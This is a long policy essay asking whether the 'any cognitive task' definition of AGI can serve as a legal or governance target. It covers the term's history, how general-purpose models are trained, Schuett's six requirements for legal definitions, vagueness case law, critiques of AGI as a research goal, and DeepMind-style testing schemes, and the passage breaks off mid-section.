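# Is "any cognitive task a human can do" a useful definition of AGI for governance?

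## What the definition says and what a governance target has to do

The most familiar definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do any cognitive task a human can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts activities as cognitive if they involve processing information, solving problems, making decisions and thinking creatively, which includes drafting a contract but not laying bricks. Several companies say they intend to build such a machine, and some governments mention it in their strategies. Whether anyone can build it is a separate question from whether lawmakers, diplomats and companies should base their rules on it. They could instead aim the rules at the kind of machine learning that produces today's general-purpose models, without deciding whether any of those models will ever match a human at every cognitive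 task.

The choice became pressing in 2026, when the argument shifted from whether AGI was coming to whether it had arrived. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and presented it as the likely onset of AGI, as *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported. The same year, *Nature* published an essay claiming that AGI was already here. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) replied that such claims mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. Two weeks after the Astra launch, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) observed that the field had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others the machines still lacked essential faculties. More facts about the models would not settle all of this, because competing ways of applying the term can give different verdicts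 on the same system, as *A Design-Science framework for adjudicating claims about AGI (DAF-AGI)* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out. If a legislator had put "AGI" into a statute in 2020 without defining it, a court would now have to choose between them.

### How the wording changed

An early version comes from Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud feared that fully automated production would let rival states rearm at enormous speed, and he used the term artificial general intelligence for software that could run such production without people. He meant systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a person would otherwise have to think. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and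 planning a battle. The machine need not resemble a brain or be conscious, so long as it can take the person's place. Gubrud did not expect machines to stop at the human level, and thought AI would probably "evolve through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

The term spread in the following decade for a different reason. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that researchers adopted it because they thought their colleagues were too absorbed in single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's research. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI, which can do only a small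 range of things. Todd also credits Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with defining the idea more precisely that year as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That definition doesn't mention humans and describes a quantity that an agent can have more or less of, with no level at which the agent becomes an AGI. Goertzel still thinks this way, and told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

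Physical skill has dropped out of the common definitions of AGI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", and a later test, often credited to Steve Wozniak of Apple, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots turned out to be bad at such physical tasks, an example of Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell says the definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks largely because it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with objects. They then narrowed further, she says, to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

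In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's later language is looser. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define the term, and describes the goal as putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible.

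Reports written to inform policy have mostly gone back to defining AGI by tasks. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, a research group that tests AI models, sets a higher bar. It defines AGI as AI that takes over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and does it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists some twenty definitions of AGI by task performance alone.

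| Version | Range of tasks | Human standard | Physical work | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | The human brain, in complexity and speed | Yes, wherever it needs a mind | Taking a person's place |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | A wide range of environments | None | Open | Achieving goals |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Open | Outperforming people at work of economic value |
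| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | All or almost all cognitive tasks | "Human performance" | No | Performance on tasks |
| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work | An expert | No | Automating the work |

### What hangs on the differences

If AGI must be able to do "any" cognitive task a human can do, a system that keeps failing at one task doesn't qualify, however well it does on the rest. This matters because current models have "jagged" abilities, meaning they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Requiring "almost all" tasks would allow for a single failure, but it would also require counting tasks, which have no natural unit. Programming could be one task or ten thousand. OpenAI's definition offers a way to count by weighting tasks by their economic value, but prices change. If machines take over some kind of work and it becomes cheap, that work makes up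 a smaller share of the "economically valuable work" used to judge the next machine.

A definition that compares a machine with "a human" doesn't specify which human. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to requiring novel problem-solving at the level of a genius. A commenter disagreed, replying that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most people lack, and that those abilities are what made AGI alarming in the older literature. I doubt either side will give way, because they want the word for different purposes. The first is asking what general intelligence is and wants ordinary people to qualify, while the second is asking when a machine becomes dangerous and has little reason to care about the average person. The best-known people in the debate disagree just as widely. According to a 2025 column in the Taipei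 Times, the journalists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose mean AI that can do almost any single cognitive task as well as a person, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI mean AI that can do work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and Elon Musk means AI "smarter than the smartest human".

Whether a definition is based on ability or economic effect determines when anyone can apply it. METR lists two proposed tests of economic effect, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. Both are measurable, but the systems need time to spread through the economy first, so it may be possible to apply the label only in retrospect, as LawAI warns of impact-based terms in general. A model can have the ability in a laboratory long before then. One author in LawAI's collection also distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a human does, regardless of price or speed, from AI cheap enough to replace a human.

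Some researchers would not measure task performance at all. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He said it would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. By that standard, a model could pass every task on a list and still not count as truly intelligent.

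### General-purpose AI and how developers make it

General-purpose AI is a much weaker idea than AGI, and it already exists. Bengio and colleagues use the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as opposed to narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. Their definition contains no comparison with people. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, meets the definition because scientists can adapt such models to several kinds of problem, but hardly anyone would call it an AGI.

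In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He concludes that AGI arrived with those early models, which shows how much people who disagree with him rely on comparison with humans. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, notes that "AGI" was a useful term for systems beyond the narrow ones that existed at the time. The best current systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a single direction for progress.

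Any AGI would also be a general-purpose AI, though not every general-purpose AI is an AGI. A rule about general-purpose AI would therefore still apply if someone built an AGI. According to LawAI, an advantage of terms such as "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" (a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses) is that they set no upper limit on what the system can do.

Developers build today's leading general-purpose models in broadly the same way, which Bengio and colleagues describe stage by stage. The core of each model is a neural network, a program made of simple units connected in layers, where each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. During training, the network processes examples, and when it makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt, without anyone writing rules for the task.

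Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Developers gather and clean a huge body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and run the network through billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next word of a passage. Agüera y Arcas argues that no system can do this well without picking up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and this is why this one task yields such broad ability. Pretraining runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months and produces a "base model", which has wide knowledge but no particular use.

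Developers then shape the base model through post-training. They may train it further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which gives the model a positive signal for good outputs and a negative one for bad. People can supply that signal by rating answers, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often supply it by checking whether the answer is right. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and using more computing power for those steps at the time of use can let a model solve harder problems. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025 a growing share of improvement has come from post-training and from computing at the time of use, though larger pretraining runs continue to help.

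Finally, developers put the model into a system with an interface, filters and access to the web or other software. "Scaffolding" means additional programs around a model that let it plan, pursue goals and act. With enough scaffolding, the system becomes an agent, which can use tools and carry out long tasks with little or no human oversight. The same model can be used in many products, including some from companies that had no part in training it.

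Developers measure the scale of training by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. LawAI describes a proposal to define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that much arithmetic, and a hundred thousand such chips at full speed would take just under twelve days.

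Developers can estimate this number before training starts, which makes it attractive to regulators. But it measures an input, and LawAI calls it a potentially unstable proxy for the abilities that worry people. The review raises a larger problem for any rule tied to a method. Researchers might reach very powerful AI another way, perhaps through a scientific breakthrough in a small team without a large computing budget, and a rule written for huge training runs would miss it. A definition based on what the machine can do avoids this problem because it applies however the machine is built, which is a real advantage for those who want rules to name AGI.

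### Four jobs for a governance target

A governance target is the thing someone builds a rule around. It can set the scope of a law, trigger a duty, define a forbidden outcome or set a time frame for planning. These uses have different requirements, so a definition that works for one may fail for another. Much of the disagreement over AGI as a target seems easier to resolve once it is clear which use each side has in mind.

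A rule's scope is the set of systems or developers it applies to. A statute's definitions determine who must comply and what an agency may enforce, so a company should be able to tell whether a model is covered, preferably before training it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible". But even a precise definition can fail. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. The threshold was clear, but ordinary computers soon exceeded it, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade. LawAI treats this as a case of "governance misspecification", in which the term in a rule stands in for what lawmakers care about but stops matching it over time.

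A trigger is an event or measurement that brings a duty or right into force. Many AI companies already use triggers in if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability, for instance in cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, typically with this structure. For a trigger to work, informed people, including the party that loses money when the event happens, have to agree on whether it has happened by a given date. Broad recognition of the event is not enough. OpenAI and Microsoft once used AGI as a trigger in their contract. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler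 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

A forbidden outcome is one that nobody may bring about, and its wording can also leave a gap. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s prohibits states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. With a ban on AGI, an authority that waited for proof would act too late, because a system meets the any-task definition only once it can already do the tasks. The authority would need some earlier sign. There is still a good argument for naming AGI as the forbidden outcome, because doing so would support public debate better than a threshold in FLOP. Leading companies say they are trying to build AGI, and LawAI sees democratic value in letting the public debate that goal, and perhaps reject it, even if the companies turn out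 to be wrong about their ability to reach it.

A definition used as a planning horizon only has to tell people what to prepare for, so it can be fairly vague. LawAI points out that governments have environmental policies even though nobody can say exactly where "the environment" ends. Gubrud used AGI as a planning horizon when he asked how automated arms production would affect deterrence. Bengio does the same in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. He reasons from current trends and companies' declared goals that human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks is likely, and asks what would follow for security.

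Critics think that even this modest use does harm. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes AI development seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse not to act while existing systems are already affecting people. This is more an objection to bad planning than to planning itself, since a government could prepare for AGI and regulate present systems at once. Gubrud's own forecast is harder to answer. If machines develop unevenly and bypass human equivalence, some of the dangers that officials associate with AGI will come from systems that still fail at ordinary tasks, and preparations timed for a machine that can do everything will be too late for those dangers.

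## Whether a law could be written around the definition

A statute needs a more precise definition of AGI than a planning document does. A statute can cost a company money or put someone in prison, so constitutions and treaties limit how vague its terms may be. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Jonas Schuett turns those limits into six requirements for legal definitions. He applies them mainly to the term "artificial intelligence", which he thinks lawmakers should not use to set a law's scope, but they apply to any legal definition.

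| Requirement | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | The definition leaves out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | The definition takes in the cases that do | Effectiveness |
| Precise | People can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandable | Non-experts can, at least in principle, apply it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine |
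| Practicable | Applying it takes little effort and only information people normally have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | Technical progress does not make it obsolete | Good legislative practice |

The European Union's founding treaty requires proportionality, which means the Union may not do more than its objectives require. The EU's Court of Justice describes legal certainty as requiring that people be able to find out exactly what their obligations are. The American vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional right to due process. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a law violates this right if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning" and disagree about how it applies. A court can strike down a law that breaks one of these principles, but a law that is merely impracticable or inflexible is only badly drafted. Schuett considered only EU and US law,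 and he admits that scoring a definition against the list is subjective.

Existing definitions of AI did badly when Schuett scored them. They were flexible, but vague and far too broad, since they covered harmless things like game-playing programs. He did not score the any-task definition of AGI, which has almost the opposite problem.

### The any-task definition against the six requirements

Over-inclusion is a small worry if the definition is read strictly, because it then covers very few systems, perhaps none so far. A machine that could do any cognitive task a person can do could also plan a cyberattack or run a fraud, so few lawmakers would regret covering it. Over-inclusion becomes a bigger worry if drafters loosen the wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban AI that matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which might describe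 chatbots already on sale.

Under-inclusion is much more serious, because the definition leaves out any system that fails at even one task, however dangerous it is. Schuett found a similar fault in definitions of AI that require a system to achieve its goals. Those definitions would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, even though that failure is what makes the car dangerous. A developer could also escape an AGI law by deliberately making a model bad at something harmless, such as composing limericks. Drafters could respond by covering any system that someone could easily modify to qualify, but lawyers would then dispute what counts as an easy modification.

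The definition is precise in the narrow sense that one failure is enough to prove a machine does not meet it. But because the definition covers "any" cognitive task, no number of successes can quite prove that a machine does meet it, since there is always another task to try. If a law banned building an AGI without permission, almost every accused developer would therefore be acquitted. The developer would need to find only one cognitive task that people can do and the machine can't, while the prosecutor would have to show that no such task exists.

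The definition gets less precise as machines improve and the remaining failures become debatable. Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. For example, if a person solves a problem once, from memory, it is unclear whether a model that solves it with a search engine and a thousand attempts equals that person.

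Aguilera Briones also examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other types of definition, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts should be treated with some caution.

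People disagree about whether a model is AGI even when they use the same definition. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met at least OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was one of many who disagreed. Both follow the field closely, and the definition is only one sentence long. Their disagreement is close to the problem the Supreme Court described in 1926, when it held that a law is too vague if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning and differ on how it applies.

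The definition is easy to read, and most people will think they understand it. Schuett calls the understandability of AI definitions "debatable" partly because popular culture leads people to imagine machines as human. The same problem applies at least as much to AGI, because this definition compares machines to humans.

The any-task definition is also hard to apply. Schuett rejects the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as a legal standard because courts could not run it every time they had to classify a system. The any-task definition would require an open-ended series of tests. Developers also generally cannot measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another LawAI paper. A law that depends on those abilities can therefore control a model's release but has trouble controlling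 its development.

The definition's best feature is its flexibility, since it would still apply if developers changed how they build AI. But flexibility is only good practice in drafting a law, and the definition is also imprecise, which could lead a court to strike the law down.

### Schuett's substitute

Schuett briefly considers how a law on AGI could define its scope. A definition by technical method would be risky because researchers disagree about whether today's methods can produce AGI. A definition by application makes little sense because AGI is distinguished by having no particular application. The remaining option is a definition by capability. AGI's decisive capability is its generality, and Schuett doubts that anyone can define generality well enough for a law, mainly because he expects any definition to be "highly vague".

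He proposes that lawmakers instead define capabilities that could lead to AGI. His example is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that could design better machines could set off an intelligence explosion. A law aimed at recursive self-improvement is attractive because it would apply before AGI arrived.

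Taken literally, though, the definition is far too broad. A chess program that learns by playing against itself iteratively improves its performance, and so does a music service that adjusts its recommendations every night. Schuett used game-playing programs as an example of systems that need no regulation.

A definition based on self-improvement is also too narrow. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous whether or not it can improve itself. Human engineers might also build AGI step by step without a self-improving machine. And a model that designs its successor improves a different model's performance, not its own, so a developer could argue that the law does not apply to the process that worried Good.

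The substitute is slightly more precise than AGI because it concerns one ability. But the wording doesn't specify how much improvement counts, over how many rounds, or with how much human help, so an agent that keeps notes on its mistakes and does better next time might qualify. The definition is easy to read, although specialists will think of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and lay readers will think of ordinary learning. It is also flexible because it doesn't mention a method.

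The substitute is more practical because it requires a single kind of experiment rather than a test of everything people can do. An evaluator could give a system its own code and a fixed amount of computing power, then measure whether each version outperforms the one before. The evaluator would still have to wait until the system existed, and would want to be very sure of the laboratory's security before running the experiment.

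Schuett anticipates most of this in his own scoring of capability definitions. He rates them as precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, but both over- and under-inclusive when used alone. For instance, vending machines and industrial robots can both move physical objects, but their risks are very different. He therefore recommends combining several elements in one definition. As an illustration, a law might cover general-purpose models that can, without human help, do most of the research needed to train a more capable successor. This wording would exclude the chess program and the music service. It resembles fully automated AI research and development, a milestone that Toner prefers to AGI. It also brings back the word "most", so someone would have to decide what share of the research counts.

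### Why the last task sets the date

The under-inclusion problem can be put more exactly. Suppose that the any-task definition covers n tasks, and let tᵢ be the date on which AI first reaches human level at task i. To keep things simple, suppose also that systems never lose abilities and that one system combines them all. Some system then meets the definition on date T, the latest of the n dates:

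T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Now suppose a danger requires human-level ability at only some of the tasks. It becomes possible on date D, when AI reaches that level at the last of those tasks. Because they are all included in the n tasks, D can't be later than T. The dates are the same only if the danger requires a task that AI can't do at human level until T. Dropping the simplifying assumptions doesn't change the order, since any system that can do every task can do the ones the danger requires.

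How often D comes before T depends on which tasks the danger requires. If it requires k of the n tasks, and each task is equally likely to come last, the chance that D equals T is k/n, or one in twenty for a danger that requires five tasks out of a hundred. In practice, some tasks are more likely to come last than others. Developers have put great effort into programming, where a computer can often check the answer, so the skills behind cyberattacks will probably come early. A danger that depends on managing people for months might come late.

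Here is an example with four tasks. The dates are invented and are not forecasts.

| Task | Invented date of human-level ability |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | March 2026 |
| Running a long project without help | June 2027 |
| Troubleshooting a biology experiment | January 2028 |
| Seeing from a video why a party guest is embarrassed | September 2031 |

A cyberattack without human direction requires finding flaws in software and running a long project, so it becomes possible in June 2027. If guiding a novice through making a biological weapon requires running a long project and troubleshooting experiments, that becomes possible in January 2028. No system meets the any-task definition until September 2031, when one understands the party. A law that took effect when AGI arrived would be more than four years late for the cyberattack and almost four years late for the weapon.

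Changing "any" to "almost all" helps only partly. If three of the four tasks are enough, a system meets the definition in January 2028, so the law is in time for the biological weapon but seven months late for the cyberattack. Under the looser definition, a danger could also arise either before or after a system qualifies, because it may depend on the task the system can skip. For example, a fraud that relied on reading people's embarrassment would become possible years after the system qualified as AGI.

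The argument matters in practice because AI's abilities are jagged. Toner notes that people once had reason to expect AI to progress smoothly, perhaps from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. AI would then have reached human level at every task at about the same time, and a law triggered by the last task would have been only slightly late. Current systems could reach human level at the first and last tasks many years apart, and the law could be late by up to that long.

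The argument does not establish whether dangers that require more than human ability would come before or after AI that meets the any-task definition. If a danger requires an AI that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than any person, developers might build that AI long before or long after one that can do every human cognitive task. If the danger requires superhuman ability at every task, the definition would be met first, because a machine that beats people at everything has already matched them at everything. Schuett has this danger in mind when he writes that humanity could become the second most intelligent species and permanently lose its influence over the future. For someone who worries mainly about that outcome, AI that meets the definition would be an early warning, although nobody knows how early. The definition therefore deserves to be taken more seriously in a ban on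 superintelligence than in a law about cyberattacks.

Other harms depend less on what a machine can do than on how widely people use it. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's important effects will come through slow adoption, and that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold. If they are right, a government could not use either T or D to predict when those effects will come.

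### Courts and vague terms

Lawyers can answer complaints about vagueness by pointing out that laws are full of imprecise words and courts manage to apply them. Schuett replies that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is an extremely vague term. He adds that leaving the definition to judges would only pass the problem to them, since their definition would have to meet the same requirements. He concedes that the preference for a definition in the statute partly reflects legal tradition. Lawyers from civil-law countries, like him, tend to want one, while common-law lawyers are more used to letting courts develop definitions case by case.

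A recent American case supports the reply up to a point. A California law requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused, in a decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He accepted that the phrase might not be clear on its own, but the statute lists twelve topics the summary must cover. xAI also said it did not know what "dataset" meant, and Bernal noted that the company had used the word easily in its own complaint. The ruling is preliminary. On November 18 xAI asked an appeals court to reverse it, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California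 force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

The phrase survived because the statute listed what it covered and the industry already used the key words in a fairly settled way. "AGI" has no settled meaning, even among the companies that say they are building it. A legislature could list the tasks and the required level at each, but then the list, rather than the term "AGI", would determine what the law covered. Schuett similarly called the term "AI" in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act an "empty shell", because the draft's annexes of techniques and high-risk uses determined its scope.

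The penalty also matters, because American courts generally tolerate less vagueness in criminal law than in business regulation. The California case concerned a duty to publish information. A ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose, with up to 20 years in prison, would face a stricter vagueness test. Even much less ambitious terms attract lawsuits. The law firm Baker Botts reports that xAI has also sued Colorado, alleging that "high-risk artificial intelligence system" is unconstitutionally vague.

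In 2024 the Supreme Court changed who resolves vague terms in United States statutes. Its ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* abolished Chevron deference, a doctrine that required courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The LawAI paper on frontier models illustrates the change with a dispute over the words "small electric motor" in an energy law. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of between a quarter of a horsepower and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. A judge hearing the same case now might instead decide which side had read the statute better.

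If Congress wrote "AGI" into a law and left the details open, a judge could end up choosing which humans and tasks to compare, without a measurable quantity like horsepower to go by. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, concludes that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. That seems too strong, because according to the LawAI paper, the decision still allows an agency to define a term if Congress explicitly tells it to, and makes only implied permission doubtful. Congress could therefore order an agency to define AGI, and the agency would then face Schuett's six requirements.

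Drafters could also avoid the term. According to Cavello and colleagues, nearly all legal definitions of AI descend from four models, none of which is a definition of AGI. In the handbook's last chapter, Nicholas Garcia suggests that some laws about AI need not define AI. They could target the harm directly, as laws against discrimination and unsafe products already do. He warns that a law built around one technology can become outdated, as early American telecommunications law did. It was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits and had no clear place for data networks. His advice is good where the harm is familiar and a court can remedy it afterwards, but it is less help to people who fear that AGI would do something unprecedented and irreversible.

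### Clear from afar

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area, which has no sharp boundary. A driver leaving New York knows which way to go, but two passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived when they are an hour outside San Francisco. Toner makes the same point by calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" that the best systems have now entered.

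The comparison explains why a vague term served researchers well for twenty years but would serve a legislature badly, since a law has to be applied to particular cases. Sam Altman made a similar concession about when AGI will arrive. "You and I will probably not agree on the month or even the year", he said in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American.

Lawmakers write laws for the Bay Area even though its edges are vague. California's statute on the region's transport planning names nine counties, so it doesn't matter whether a place near the edge feels like part of the Bay Area. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because county lines already existed. Lawmakers could also draw a boundary around AGI by choosing tasks, scores and testing conditions. The result would be usable, but it would no longer be the "any cognitive task" definition. People would also have more reason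 to dispute it, because drafters would have no existing lines between cognitive tasks to follow.

### The case against AGI as a research goal

The most developed attack on the concept of AGI is about science rather than law. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The paper describes six "traps": the term AGI makes people think they agree when they do not, encourages bad science, hides value judgments behind technical language, makes what researchers pursue depend on money and luck, lets researchers put off hard decisions by appealing to generality, and helps exclude communities and disciplines from setting the field's direction.

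The false appearance of agreement would be at least as troublesome in a parliament or a treaty negotiation, where delegates could all vote to restrict AGI but commit to different things. Still, a contested concept can be useful in law. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite researchers who consider privacy a permanently contested idea and see this as a strength, because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. Governments have passed many privacy laws without settling what privacy is, usually by regulating particular acts, such as collecting or selling personal data.

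Their complaint about generality applies almost unchanged to law. They call the problem "generality debt", by analogy with software shortcuts that someone has to fix later, and list eight meanings of generality in machine learning. One of their distinctions would matter in court. A system might be general because it can already do many tasks, or because someone could train it to do any task. Under the second meaning, a developer could be liable for abilities that the model does not yet have. If a statute used the word "general" without defining it, a judge would have to choose between the two meanings, perhaps years after the developer had to decide whether to comply.

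Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers often take a high score on a test of "language understanding" as proof of understanding, without showing that the test measures it. A regulator who relied on such a score to classify a model as AGI could expect the developer's lawyers to raise the same objection in court.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart sorted definitions of AGI and found incompatible values in them. A definition based on economically valuable work, for example, gives little weight to unpaid care. Presenting such a choice as neutral is a fault in science, but legislatures exist partly to make choices of this kind. They should make the choice openly in the text of the law rather than leave it to whoever designs the test.

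The remaining traps are mostly about how research works. Fashion and funding may push scientists toward a poorly chosen goal, but a law can prohibit something whether or not it is a good research goal. Exclusion matters in lawmaking too, though legislatures and agencies already have hearings and public comment periods, however imperfect, to address it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better. They can't rule out that this would work, but they think a single goal for the whole field would still crowd out others, and that no definition could fix the hype around the word. These objections are weaker against a statute, which doesn't have to unite a research field and can define a word for its own purposes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial for collective action, as with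 climate change. An international agreement to prevent a catastrophe looks more like climate policy than a research agenda. Someone could therefore accept their whole case against pursuing AGI and still want governments to prohibit AGI.

Their advice to be specific does apply to law, and Aguilera Briones extends it from the definition to the people in charge of it. A usable standard would have to establish who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, who checks the certification and who may revise the threshold. A safety standard written by the company it regulates is suspect even if it is technically sound. A legislature could settle all of this while leaving AGI loosely defined, for example by giving the decision to an independent panel, but the panel would still need a way to test a machine against everything a person can do.

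## Attempts to test whether a system meets the definition

Nobody can test a machine on everything a person can do, so researchers test it on a sample of tasks. They have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, and a rule for combining the results into one verdict. The any-task definition doesn't specify which tasks or people to use. It does imply that a machine must not fail at any task, but almost every published scheme uses a more lenient rule.

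GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case, because independent testers have published detailed results for it.

### Levels and faculties

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme. The scheme rates how well a system performs (depth) separately from how broad its abilities are (breadth). Depth has six levels, and breadth is either "narrow" or "general".

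| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | About that of an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every person |

AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is a narrow system at level 4. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a general system has to reach a level on most tasks to be rated at that level, and the best chatbots of about 2024 reached only level 1. Aguilera Briones notes that level 2, "Competent AGI", is the level that matches what most people had previously meant by AGI.

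The percentiles improve on "a human" because they specify both a group of people and a place within it. The treatment of breadth is cruder. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to making breadth all or nothing and proposed five levels instead. An agent at the fourth level can work in the majority of human cognitive domains, and an agent at the fifth can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks, which matches the any-task definition. A graded scale lets a regulator describe a system that is broad but incomplete, though someone still has to decide what counts as one domain.

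The levels came without a set of tests. In March 2026, DeepMind researchers proposed a way to build one in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give each system a wide range of tasks for every faculty. The tasks would be private, to keep the answers out of models' training data, and an outside party would audit the tasks.

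A large sample of people would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent all adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

They do not say where on the profile AGI begins. They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or one in 1,024, would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but many competent adults would still fail to meet even the median standard.

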